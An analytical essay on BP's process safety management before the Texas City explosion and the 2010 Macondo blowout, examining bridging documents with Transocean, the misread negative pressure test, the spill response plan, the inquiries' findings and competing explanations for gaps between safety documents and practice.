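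BP's group-wide safety system, OMS, required contracts to include terms that made contractors' work consistent with it. If an existing contract lacked these terms, BP had to try to amend it "immediately or on renewal".

In May 2009 the Gulf drilling unit issued guidance called "The Way We Work". It still required a bridging document, but one that connected the contractor's safety system to the unit's Safe Practices Manual. The manual, which BP had first issued in 2002, dealt largely with personal safety and industrial hygiene, contained little about process safety and did not refer to OMS. Staff could therefore follow the guidance and produce a bridging document that missed the danger the drilling practice addressed.

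BP's next opportunity to apply OMS to the rig was its contract with Transocean. The two companies had agreed in 1998 that Transocean's safety system would govern work on the rig, supplemented by a bridging document. On 28 September 2009 they revised the contract's health and safety terms in Amendment 38. BP had developed terms for offshore rigs that included OMS, but did not use them here. The amendment instead introduced GHSER, which OMS had replaced the year before, and did not mention OMS or the drilling practice.

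An exhibit to the contract contained some stronger conditions, including reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and assessing major accident hazards. These were to take effect when the contract came up for renewal on 18 September 2010, five months after the blowout. OMS allowed BP to wait for renewal, but BP was already revising the safety terms and still wrote a superseded system into them, which is harder to defend.

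The bridging document itself was five pages long and dated from September 2008, a month before the drilling practice. Senior managers from both companies had signed it. Its main table covered six topics:

- fall protection;
- personal protective equipment;
- travel;
- general safe work practices;
- incident reporting;
- dive operations.

Incident reporting can serve process safety as well as personal safety, but the CSB classed the other five as personal safety. Some of BP's extra requirements went slightly further, such as the rule that a worker could not stay on for more than 28 consecutive days in a 42-day period without a management of change review. Texas City had no such check in 2005. The companies also promised in the document that a joint steering team would meet every quarter to resolve gaps between the two systems, but they set no date for forming it. They had updated the document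 four times, for matters such as scaffolding, electrical safety and a change in who was in charge of the document.

BP's practice called for a written agreement with Transocean on well control, but the two companies had not written one. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) summarises the federal investigation, which found that the bridging document did not address well control. The crew did have instructions for handling a kick, because Transocean had trained them in its own manual and they worked from that.

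BP learned of the wider problem shortly before the accident. In February 2010 it asked a team to examine the bridging documents on its contracted rigs. The team found that most were out of date or poorly understood, and that many contractors' supervisors did not understand their own company's safety system well. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by members of a centre for research on catastrophic risk, accused BP of a "trip-and-fall compliance mentality". The phrase is a fair description of the Deepwater Horizon's bridging document, though a sweeping judgement on a large company.

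### Transocean's own hazard assessment

If Transocean's system was to govern the rig, it had to deal with blowouts. Transocean's policies provided for this on paper. Crews planned routine jobs themselves, while more complex or dangerous jobs were supposed to get more thorough analysis, with responsibility held higher in the company. Three kinds of study at the highest level covered all of a rig's major hazards. Every rig had to have a current version of one of them, but the manual gave little guidance on which to choose.

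The Deepwater Horizon had the simplest of the three, a Major Hazard Risk Assessment from August 2004. Transocean's manual required reviews and updates, but nobody had revised the assessment in almost six years. It was also a generic study of the rig, done before the rig was assigned to Macondo, so it could not cover the risks specific to the Macondo well.

The assessment rated the consequences of a blowout as "extremely severe" and the likelihood as low, which made it a medium risk. The method was flawed because it counted an accident as low likelihood if staff knew it had happened somewhere in the industry, and as medium only if it had happened on the Deepwater Horizon itself. The crew therefore could not rate a blowout as moderately likely until their own rig had had one. Transocean made no recommendations on the blowout hazard. The CSB also found no record that Transocean had worked out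 what people would need to do for the blowout preventer to close in time, although the device depended on a crew noticing the kick and acting.

Transocean, too, had a weaker version of ALARP. Under its policy, staff had to judge whether the risk reduction justified the effort and cost, but the cost did not have to be grossly disproportionate before the company could reject a safeguard. If a safeguard cost $2 million and would prevent an estimated $1.5 million of harm, staff could reject it under Transocean's wording but would probably have to install it under the usual definition.

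In April 2010 Lloyd's Register, which Transocean had hired to review its safety systems, reported that offshore workers were confused about which tools to use and when. Transocean's policy required them to quantify hazards and reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but there was no procedure for this. After the accident Transocean's investigators acknowledged that other countries required more effective methods, and that regulation influenced how much analysis the company did. Transocean had not used its more rigorous methods at Macondo because American rules did not require them. As the CSB argues, this is hard to reconcile with a claim to have reduced risk to ALARP, since the company was already using better methods elsewhere.

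The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana credited Transocean's training with helping everyone who survived the first explosions to get off the rig. But that training limited deaths after a blowout, and the 2004 assessment had done little to prevent one.

### The case for BP

BP contested much of this account at trial, arguing in part that OMS was a genuine reform that took time. Fox News' *First BP executive testifies at Gulf oil spill trial* reports that Robert Bea, who testified against BP, called its failure to apply OMS to the rig "tragic" and "egregious", but agreed under cross-examination that the company had made "significant efforts" on safety management as early as 2003. The plaintiffs said that BP had introduced OMS on only one of the seven rigs it owned or leased in the Gulf, and Oil & Gas IQ reports that they dismissed the rollout as "all analysis and no action".

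The slow rollout does not by itself show bad faith, because a large company cannot replace its safety system everywhere at once, and it was reasonable for BP to begin with the production sites it ran itself. The rules that protected the wells still waiting for OMS matter more. BP told the court that its existing systems were already perfectly good and that OMS would only have improved them. This is hard to accept for the risk register, at least, because BP had found in its own draft plan that major accidents were missing from such registers.

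BP also argued that Transocean's system was supposed to govern the rig. Mike Brock, a BP lawyer, suggested that it was standard in the industry to give the contractor primary responsibility as long as the two companies' systems were compatible. According to Oil & Gas IQ, a marine expert called by BP said that imposing OMS on a chartered vessel would have been illegal under maritime law.

Much of this argument is sensible. A crew that moves between clients is probably safer if it always follows the same rules, as the CSB accepts, and it would have been a mistake for BP to make Transocean's drillers learn a second system. But the argument does not cover BP's own tasks, such as assessing the well's risks, training its well site leaders and entering the March kick in its reporting system. The bridging document also did not require BP to take over the ship. Drilling Contractor's *Continued collaboration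 in people, equipment and processes key to enhancing well control* reports that BP later updated its well control practices and used bridging documents to align them with contractors' policies. Since BP could do this after Macondo, maritime law is unlikely to have stopped it from doing so earlier.

Other operators, like BP, had weak arrangements with contractors. In 2012 and 2013 NSOAF, a forum of North Sea offshore regulators, audited well control on rigs in five countries. It often found that nobody had effectively compared the operator's and contractor's systems, and warned that confusion over who had final responsibility for closing a well could cause dangerous delays. These findings support Brock's point that BP's approach was common, and suggest that companies often assumed two safety systems were compatible without checking.

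The best evidence in BP's favour is the court's 2014 decision. The judge found that BP had a process safety system and that it applied to Macondo, although it "applied" (his quotation marks) to the rig only by adopting and bridging Transocean's system. He added that the evidence had not shown the system to be defective or a cause of the blowout. He was not inclined to excuse BP, since in the same ruling he found it guilty of gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

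The court and the CSB disagree less than they appear to, because a system can be well designed and officially in force without people following it on a particular well. The judge was deciding liability, and he devoted three paragraphs of a 153-page ruling to process safety. He found that the system formally covered the rig and that nobody had proved the system caused the accident. The CSB examined whether people did what the system required, and its examples show that they often did not.

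However, the ruling is a good reason to be cautious about what caused the blowout. Nobody has shown that applying OMS in full would have prevented it. BP's internal investigation did not examine how its management systems had failed, because BP maintained that they had not caused the accident. A longer bridging document might have made no difference on the night. An investigation of the March kick and a joint major-accident study are more likely to have helped, because both would have directed attention to how quickly the crew could recognise a kick and close the well.

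## Macondo: decisions on the rig and the oil spill response plan

Since BP had applied little of OMS to the Macondo well, the people closing it in April 2010 had few written rules for their most important decisions. The fullest account of those decisions is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created a month after the blowout. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, led the inquiry into what happened on the rig. He had no subpoena power, both BP well site leaders from the day of the blowout declined to speak to his team, and many of the Transocean crew members involved had died. The team's evidence on pressures and times is strong because it comes from recorded data, but its evidence on what people said to each other comes largely from BP's interview notes and a few survivors.

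### The changing plan for closing the well

The Deepwater Horizon's crew was due to secure the well and leave, a procedure called temporary abandonment. A cheaper rig would later prepare the well for production. Federal rules required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seafloor. BP also wanted the Deepwater Horizon to install a lockdown sleeve, which holds the top of the well's inner steel casing in place during production. Operators normally do this later, but a BP manager had pointed out that using the Deepwater Horizon would save five and a half days of rig time and more than $2 million.

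BP did not start writing the procedure in earnest until 12 April, when a well site leader complained that the rig was "in the dark". A drilling engineer, Brian Morel, sent a draft that day. The procedure then kept changing until the morning of the blowout.

| Version | Cement plug | Negative pressure test | Lockdown sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 933 feet below the seafloor, in seawater | None | Before the plug |
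| 14 April | 3,300 feet below, in mud | After the plug | Last |
| 15 April | 3,300 feet below, in seawater | Before removing mud from the well | Last |
| 20 April | 3,300 feet below, in seawater | Partway through removing the mud | Last |

The order of the steps mattered because the mud was holding back the oil and gas. Pressing the sleeve into place took 100,000 pounds of force, which BP planned to get from the weight of about 3,000 feet of pipe hanging beneath it. If the sleeve went in last, the plug had to sit below that pipe. BP's engineers also preferred to set the plug in seawater. The crew would therefore have to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level first. Until the plug was in, the only physical barrier in the well would be the cement at the bottom. The only backup was the blowout preventer, which depended on the crew noticing a kick.

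BP argued that this procedure was necessary in the circumstances. The Chief Counsel's team disagreed, with good reason. At another well in the Gulf, BP had produced the same force with drill collars, a heavier kind of pipe, and had set the plug only 1,600 feet below the seafloor. BP also had drill collars on the Deepwater Horizon by 17 April, but the crew had other pipe stacked and ready to use, and assembling the collars would have taken time.

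The team found no evidence that BP had formally analysed the risks of any of these changes, or of the procedure as a whole. On 15 April Morel emailed his colleagues to ask whether anyone had a problem with setting a deep plug in seawater. A senior engineer replied, "Seems ok to me." The head of the engineering team later admitted there had been "no structured approval process". BP and Transocean both had management of change programmes, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that they did not assess the hazards before making several changes that could weaken the well's barriers.

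A quick review of each change might not have helped much, because most of them were defensible on their own. Installing the sleeve early can even make a well safer. The danger came from combining the changes, and nobody was responsible for reviewing the combination. BP's drilling practice required two independently tested barriers between the reservoir and the surface, but left the engineers to decide for each well where to put them and how to install them.

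It was also unclear who could have stopped the changes. BP had reorganised its Gulf drilling unit at the start of April, separating engineering from operations. This left the head of drilling for the whole Gulf as the lowest-ranking manager responsible for both. On 17 April John Guide, who led the wells team from shore, wrote to his supervisor that the well site leaders were at their wits' end over last-minute changes. "The operation is not going to succeed if we continue in this manner," he wrote, and asked what authority he had. The supervisor replied that they should stay positive and accept some late changes, since nobody could have planned for the conditions in the well. The supervisor later said he had taken the email as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that reading.

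The regulator was not much of a check either. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then oversaw offshore drilling, approved the unusually deep plug less than 90 minutes after BP applied. BP later changed the timing of the pressure test without telling MMS, although it had asked the agency to approve a similar change at another well in 2006.

### The negative pressure test

A negative pressure test was the crew's one good way to find out whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the surrounding rock. If the well is sealed, nothing flows and the pressure stays constant, but if the pressure rises, oil or gas is getting in.

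On the afternoon of 20 April the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the upper part of the well. They closed a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the pipe to shut out the weight of the mud above. They then opened the drill pipe at the rig to release the pressure, and closed it again. On the first attempt they could not get the pressure below 260 pounds per square inch, and it climbed back to 1,262. Fluid was leaking down past the rubber seal, so they tightened it. On the second attempt the pressure fell to zero but returned to at least 773, and about 15 barrels of fluid came out, where three to five would have been normal. On the third attempt it fell to zero again and then rose to 1,400, roughly the pressure they would have seen with no cement at the bottom of the well.

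According to the BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe to a "bladder effect". The heavy mud above the rubber seal was supposedly pressing on it and transmitting pressure into the well below. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes these accounts. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted agreed that no such effect exists. Even if it did, the crew would have released the extra pressure each time they opened the pipe.

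One of the well site leaders, Don Vidrine, then insisted on testing through the kill line, a separate pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer. This line showed no pressure and no flow for 30 minutes, and the group accepted the test as a success. But the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. The two pipes led to the same space, so their pressures should have matched.

Something was probably blocking the kill line, possibly the spacer, the fluid that the crew pumped between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. BP had made the spacer from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Once the material had been through the well, BP could legally dump it in the sea instead of paying to dispose of it on shore as hazardous waste. The team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. BP used about twice the normal volume and did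 no risk analysis.

Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for a negative pressure test. MMS did not require the test, so BP did more than the law required by running one. But the final written procedure on the rig contained little more than an instruction to conduct the test. The most detailed instructions came from a contractor's mud engineer, who had written them to specify how much fluid to pump. They did not include the expected pressures, the criteria for passing or what to do if the test failed. Transocean did not train its crews in the test and expected them to learn it through experience.

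BP's engineering managers said afterwards that the crew knew how to run the test and needed no more instructions. This is partly right, since the crew produced the correct evidence three times. The mistake was in interpreting it, and a written criterion would have been most useful at that step. If the procedure had told the crew to stop and phone the shore whenever pressure returned, engineers in Houston would have had to accept Anderson's theory, as well as the men on the rig.

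BP had no such rule. Mark Bly, who led its internal investigation, described calling the shore as "sort of the behavior that we expect from people". Two BP managers with engineering backgrounds were visiting the rig that day, but nobody asked them about the pressure. One of them, Pat O'Bryan, the head of drilling for the Gulf, received a written explanation of the bladder effect after the blowout and replied with several lines of question marks. A senior engineer in Houston phoned Vidrine about an hour after the test and could see the data on his screen, but Vidrine told him that the crew had resolved the problem.

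### The kick of 8 March and other warnings

After accepting the test, the crew went back to replacing mud with seawater, and the well began to flow. At about 9:30 p.m. they noticed odd pressures and stopped the pumps to investigate. They discussed the readings for about ten minutes but apparently did not do a flow check, which means looking to see whether fluid is still coming out when the pumps are off. The first explosion came at 9:49.

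Four of the people monitoring the well that evening had also been on duty for the slow response to the kick of 8 March. BP did not formally investigate that kick, but the Chief Counsel's team found that BP's technical specialists had analysed it and that on 18 March BP sent a list of lessons to its drilling staff in the Gulf. BP told them to discuss any change in the indicators at once, however subtle, and not to be afraid of false alarms. Guide told the well site leaders to "up their game" and spoke to Transocean and the company monitoring the data.

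If the crew had followed this advice on 20 April, they would probably have closed the well. Guide later conceded that the team's extra attention lasted only until around the negative pressure test. BP's lessons concerned kicks during drilling, and by then the drilling was over. A formal investigation, with its deadlines, might have had a more lasting effect. But the informal response makes it harder to argue that BP's failure to investigate was decisive.

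BP also had reason to worry about slow detection because in 2009 it had estimated that losing control of a well could kill ten or more people and cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. It was already paying to have live data from its rigs sent to Houston, where each working rig had a room with screens. But staff used the rooms for meetings, and nobody watched the data for signs of a kick.

Transocean had a closer warning on 23 December 2009, when one of its crews in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test. The tested barrier failed, and oil and gas came up the well before the crew shut it. Transocean concluded that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew. It wrote two advisories in April 2010. It put the first on a document system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could use, but did not alert them to it. It sent the second, more detailed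 advisory only to staff in the North Sea. Transocean argued that the incident was irrelevant because it involved a different phase of work and a mechanical valve instead of cement. These differences do not affect the main lesson, which was to keep watching for kicks after a barrier has passed its test.

### The rig audit of September 2009

BP checked the rig's equipment much more systematically than it checked its own plans. In September 2009 its auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the Deepwater Horizon, some of them high priority, and estimated that the work would take 3,545 hours. The count was probably too high, because Transocean had just installed a maintenance system that generated duplicate jobs and sometimes listed work for other rigs.

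BP required certain repairs before drilling could resume, and drilling resumed five days after the audit ended. The two companies then met weekly to follow up on the remaining items. By 30 March 2010 they had completed 63 of the 70 items they were tracking, and they considered another 26 unfinished items not critical to safety. In this case BP acted on the problems its safety checks found, and its response was reasonable.

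An inspection of the rig for Transocean in April found that some of the September problems remained. Transocean's documents listed 35 critical pieces of equipment that were in poor condition, worn past the manufacturer's limits, unreliable or no longer supported. The rig had not been in dry dock since it was built in 2001. Under the contract, BP paid Transocean $533,495 a day, but did not have to pay for time spent on certain repairs beyond 24 hours a month. Some of the crew thought drilling took priority over maintenance, though the Chief Counsel's team could not establish whether the contract had influenced any decision.

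The overdue maintenance jobs probably did not cause the blowout, though they are often cited against BP. The team found no reason to think that poor maintenance had contributed, apart from possible problems with the blowout preventer. Even perfect maintenance would not have corrected the misreading of the pressure test.

### The oil spill response plan

BP also had a plan for responding to a blowout. Its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), last revised that June, covered its operations across the Gulf, and MMS had approved it. Parts of it were practical. The 116-page opening guide includes contact lists, report forms and instructions for finding a slick from the air and estimating its volume from its colour.

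The plan was much less realistic about a large spill. BP claimed that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming vessels had recovered about 3% of the oil spilled at Macondo. Using the highest estimate of the spill, 5 million barrels, that is at most 150,000 barrels over the whole response, less than a third of what BP had claimed the vessels could recover in a day.

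The National Commission's main report, *Deep Water* (2011), also describes mistakes in the plan. BP listed walruses and seals among the animals that a spill might harm, although neither lives in the Gulf. It named Peter Lutz as a wildlife expert, but Lutz, a sea turtle specialist, had died several years before BP submitted the plan. Other large oil companies had nearly identical plans, and three of them also mentioned walruses. These errors did not harm the clean-up, but they suggest that neither BP nor MMS had read the plan carefully, so MMS's approval is weak evidence that anyone had tested the claim about recovery capacity.

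The most serious gap was that BP had no quick way to stop the oil at its source. Its only tested technique for a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months, according to a National Commission text that the drilling contractors' association IADC reproduces. Within a week of the explosion BP was adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new devices, but the well flowed for 87 days.

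The government was not ready to supervise this work. According to a commission staff paper cited in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts, one of whom compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. The wider response system was used to much smaller spills. It had dealt effectively with about 1,500 a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, but Macondo exposed weaknesses in planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well.

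### How the inquiries divided responsibility

BP published the first report, *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), in September, less than five months after the blowout. Its investigators made eight key findings and did not identify any single action that caused the accident. Two findings concern the cement and other barriers at the bottom of the well, and five concern the crew's response to the kick or the equipment on Transocean's rig. Only the finding on the negative pressure test names BP's staff, and it also names the Transocean crew. None of the eight findings concerns the changes to the abandonment plan. In their summary, the investigators described replacing the mud with seawater as part of "normal operations", whereas the Chief Counsel's team thought the way BP did it was unusual and dangerous.

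The National Commission concluded in January 2011 that BP, Halliburton and Transocean had all made identifiable mistakes. It said these mistakes revealed failures of risk management serious enough to cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. Its Chief Counsel traced every technical failure to management. He criticised BP for making late changes and supervising contractors poorly, and Transocean for its training and for not passing on the North Sea lessons.

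Before the cement job, three of Halliburton's four laboratory tests indicated that the cement mixture was unstable, and the fourth result was open to dispute. Halliburton had sent BP only one of these results. BP's engineers already doubted the work of the Halliburton employee responsible, but did not insist on seeing the final test before pumping began. In nine later tests for the commission, Chevron also found the mixture unstable.

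The two halves of the federal Joint Investigation Team emphasised different companies. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011), the team's findings on the well criticised BP for relying on a single cement barrier, for where it placed the casing and for adding the lockdown sleeve to the abandonment procedure. The U.S. Coast Guard, which reported on the rig, found that failures by Transocean and its crew had made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. The chair of the National Academy of Engineering's committee put most weight on the pressure test, and ENR's *Gulf Oil Spill Report Calls for Revamped Blowout Preventers* quotes him as saying that the decision to disregard the results "set the course of subsequent events".

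In September 2014 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. It found BP grossly negligent and the other two companies negligent. These percentages measure legal fault and are a poor guide to physical causes, since the failure of Halliburton's cement started the sequence of events. But BP's own report gives a sharply different impression of who was at fault, because most of its findings concern the contractors' work and Transocean's rig.

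## Competing explanations of the gap

The investigations established much of what happened at Texas City and Macondo, but people still disagree about why BP's practice differed from its documents. Five explanations are common, and they call for different remedies, from changing bonuses to writing fewer documents. They also imply that the gap should be widest in different places, so they can be roughly tested against the BP record.

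| Explanation | Where the gap should be widest |
|---|---|
| Cost pressure and bonuses | Where following a rule costs money or time and nobody's pay depends on it |
| Decentralisation | At sites whose managers can ignore safety specialists |
| Documents that serve legitimacy | In documents for outsiders who do not check them |
| Safety activity that displaces safety | Where staff spend their effort on forms, cards and audits about minor hazards |
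| Sincere but slow reform | In new rules, and at sites the reform has not yet reached |

### Cost pressure and bonuses

People who blame cost pressure rarely claim that a manager ordered anyone to break a rule. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer, was on a North Sea platform in 2003 when a gas line ruptured. BP was preparing to sell the field and was running it at minimum cost. He told the National Commission that nobody at BP was ever asked to cut corners, "but it often ends up like that", according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group also accepted that there may be no clear evidence that anyone consciously put cost before safety. It argued that people kept choosing to save time and money because those savings were certain, while the benefit of more protection was uncertain.

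Bonuses can have a similar effect by directing attention, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue in *Risky Rewards*, their book on incentives. They point out in the introduction that a company can concentrate on personal safety and neglect process safety, because the hazards are different. They think BP did this before both accidents, and they connect it with the way BP paid bonuses.

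The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found evidence of this in the Gulf. A former BP vice-president of drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, and said he had cut hundreds of millions of dollars while raising production. The vice-president at the time of the blowout told the CSB that his performance contract included several cost goals but none for process safety. BP did not give the CSB the contract. Other BP staff connected with the well had goals for reducing injuries, and many of their other safety goals were about compliance, such as completing training.

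At Transocean, financial results determined 70% of senior managers' bonuses, safety 20% and new rigs 10%. The safety part depended on recordable injury frequency, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous dropped objects. For 2010, the year of the blowout, the formula produced a safety payout of 115%. A board committee reduced this to 67.4% because of the deaths, but Transocean still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead. A formula that produced a 115% payout in the year of the blowout had little to do with process safety, but this does not show that a bonus influenced any decision on the rig.

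Cost pressure explains several of the gaps at Texas City well, such as the smaller training budget and the decision to leave the blowdown drum without a flare. But some of the rules that BP broke would have cost almost nothing to follow. Entering the March kick in the reporting system would have taken a few minutes, and two companies could have agreed in writing who does what in a kick after some meetings. BP also spent money on safeguards that the law did not require, including the negative pressure test.

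The Baker Panel said that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources to save money. *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported this as a finding of "no evidence" that executives had intentionally underfunded safety, which sounds much more as if the panel had cleared them.

### Decentralisation

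Hopkins has written a book on each accident, *Failure to Learn* (2008) on Texas City and *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) on Macondo. He puts much of the blame on BP's organisation, which gave the people who understood major hazards no authority over site managers. He is sceptical of campaigns to change front-line workers' attitudes. According to a summary in *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*, companies should instead identify and eliminate the precursors of catastrophe, with firm leadership from the top.

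At Texas City, the process safety staff reported to the health, safety and environment manager rather than to the head of the site. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, that manager had little understanding of process safety and little interest in learning about it. BP also had a corporate vice-president for health, safety and environment, but the refinery's process safety manager had no reporting link to that person. The article quotes Hopkins's advice to judge what an organisation considers important by what it centralises. By that test BP cared about costs, since it set the 25% cost target in London.

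The Baker Panel reached a similar view of all five of BP's US refineries. It listed seven functions and posts outside line management that had some connection with process safety, and called them "weak process safety voices". Three executives who were responsible for production and budgets also made some of the most important decisions about the refineries. The panel added, in a passage reproduced in the essay *The US Chemical Safety Board*, that BP had given plant managers substantial discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety.

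If this explanation is right, sites under the same corporate rules should differ widely, and they did. The panel found an open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington state, and generally at Carson in California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. BP had acquired Cherry Point and Carson when it bought the oil company ARCO, and the panel understood that their good safety cultures largely predated the purchase. BP's loose control seems to have let each refinery keep its existing habits, good or bad. Tighter control might therefore have done harm at some sites. The refinery head who refused to make the full cost cut in 1999 was also using the discretion that loose control allowed.

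Decentralisation also helps to explain why BP's Gulf operations learned so little from Texas City. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quotes Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor who served on the National Academy of Engineering's Macondo committee, as saying that BP's exploration and production business "had their own deep-seated culture" apart from refining. The central rule on dividing up well control duties, for example, stopped at the Gulf drilling unit's own guidance, which shows that a local unit could leave a central rule unapplied.

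It is less clear that more authority for specialists would have prevented the blowout. BP's April 2010 reorganisation made its Gulf engineers more independent on paper, but it left staff unsure who could stop the late changes to the plan. Authority also helps only if specialists recognise the danger, and a senior BP engineer had seen no problem with the deep plug.

### Documents that serve legitimacy

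Some sociologists doubt that the main purpose of such documents is to guide work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them. A large oil company without a safety policy would look negligent, whatever its accident record. When the formal structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the structure but lets daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They expected such organisations to avoid close inspection and to rely on everyone's good faith.

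Lee Clarke applied a related idea to disaster planning in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called plans "fantasy documents" when they cover events that nobody has enough experience to plan for realistically, such as cleaning up a huge oil spill. These plans reassure the public and regulators that an organisation has the danger under control, and may also reassure their writers. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Organisations then produce records that auditors can check, and the resulting audits reassure people.

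None of these explanations requires anyone to be lying, which makes them more plausible for a company as large as BP. Clarke's idea fits BP's oil spill response plan very closely, since MMS approved the plan although nobody had demonstrated the recovery capacity that BP claimed. It also fits the yearly certificates stating that Texas City's procedures were up to date.

But the risk register and the bridging document for Macondo were working documents that few outsiders would see, and they dealt with a blowout hardly better than the spill plan did. A wish to impress the public cannot explain that, although staff may also write documents to satisfy their own head office. BP did not avoid inspection either, since the auditors who found no trace of Texas City's emergency drills had compared the paperwork with practice, as Power would want. The refinery then failed to act on what they found, and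 theories about the symbolic value of documents explain that less well.

### Safety activity that displaces safety

In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what people do in the name of safety from whether the work is safe. Safety work includes meetings, forms, risk assessments and audits. It can continue for years without making anyone safer, because it also meets other needs, such as showing that the company cares. At worst, it takes time and attention away from the hazard.

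Ben Hutchinson, who has studied audits with Rae and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, reached a similar conclusion. According to Peter Bateman's summary of the research in the magazine *Safeguard*, audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Daniel Hummerdal lists related concerns he has heard from practitioners, including that audits encourage people to create acceptable images of their work and that accidents happen at projects whose audits show good compliance. His list shows that these concerns are familiar in the industry, but not how often they are justified.

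On the Deepwater Horizon, for example, Transocean required every crew member to submit a card every day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members told the CSB that they had 15 minutes in each shift to fill one in, which for a crew of 80 would be 20 hours of work a day. The cards mostly recorded things that are easy to see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, and were a poor way to learn about hazards such as a failing barrier deep in a well. Crew members said that the daily quota led to unnecessary observations and that safety meetings focused more on the number of cards than on their content. Some hesitated to write cards at all because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs over them.

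Transocean's president, Steven Newman, also doubted the company's measurements. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers that its leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them to answer zero, and wanted to then ask how they knew.

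All this shows that the cards did little for process safety, but not that they displaced other safety work. Nobody has established that the crew would have watched the well more closely without them. Many of the worst gaps also came from too little safety work, and cutting paperwork would not have fixed those. At Texas City, nobody carried out the pre-startup review, and on the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had no standard procedure for the negative pressure test.

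### Sincere reform that was slow or overloaded

BP's defenders can cite its spending and effort on safety after Texas City. When the Baker Panel reported in January 2007, BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted responsibility and committed $1.7 billion a year for four years to improving safety at the US refineries, according to ISHN.

The Baker Panel itself described some of the failures as well-intentioned. BP's corporate managers had imposed so many initiatives on the refineries, without enough resources or guidance on priorities, that the panel thought "initiative overload" might have weakened process safety. The panel was also charitable about BP's loss of experienced staff. Nothing went visibly wrong soon after each reorganisation or round of job cuts, so BP apparently believed it still had the skills it needed, and it noticed the loss only much later.

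BP also accepted an independent expert to monitor its progress, as the panel had recommended. In the annual report for 2009, quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*, the expert found that the US refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones on time. BP had developed most of the new systems and standards, but "much work remains to be done to fully implement them". This is good evidence for the slow-reform explanation, because an observer with access described BP's practice as lagging behind its new documents without blaming bad faith. But it covers only the refineries, not the Gulf.

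The timing also fits in the Gulf, where BP was still introducing OMS when the well blew out. But a slow rollout cannot explain why BP also broke old rules. At Texas City, the standard on blowdown drums and the guideline on supervising start-ups both dated from Amoco. BP's chief executive had told staff in October 2000, more than four years before the explosion, that the company would learn from Grangemouth. A slow rollout also cannot explain why BP wrote the superseded GHSER into its contract with Transocean in September 2009.

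A company can also describe almost any gap as work in progress. That claim can be tested only if the company says in advance when people will be working differently. BP's milestones were not a strong test, because the refineries could meet nearly all of them while much of the implementation was still undone.

### Weighing the explanations

Decentralisation probably accounts for the largest part of the BP record. It explains why rules set in London did not reach the Macondo well, and why BP's refineries differed so much. Cost pressure helps to explain which rules managers dropped when they had a choice. The idea that documents served as reassurance is most convincing for the spill plan, and slow reform is most convincing for the state of OMS in April 2010. The idea that paperwork displaced safety has the least direct evidence, although Transocean's cards are a good example of safety work aimed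 at the wrong hazards.

Which explanation people choose also depends on their purpose. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, found that the parties to an Australian inquiry selected causes based on their own interests, on what would help prevent accidents or on legal liability. The same is roughly true of the BP inquiries, since BP's own reports put more weight on the crew or the contractors than the other reports did.

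All five explanations concentrate on the company, but regulation mattered too. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. These rates are only indirect evidence about process safety, because they also count accidents to single workers. According to the Los Angeles Times, BP and Transocean already used a more comprehensive approach to safety in Norway and Britain, where the law required it. Strict regulation did not prevent the 2003 gas leak that Houston witnessed in British waters, however, and BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes on the platform corrode.

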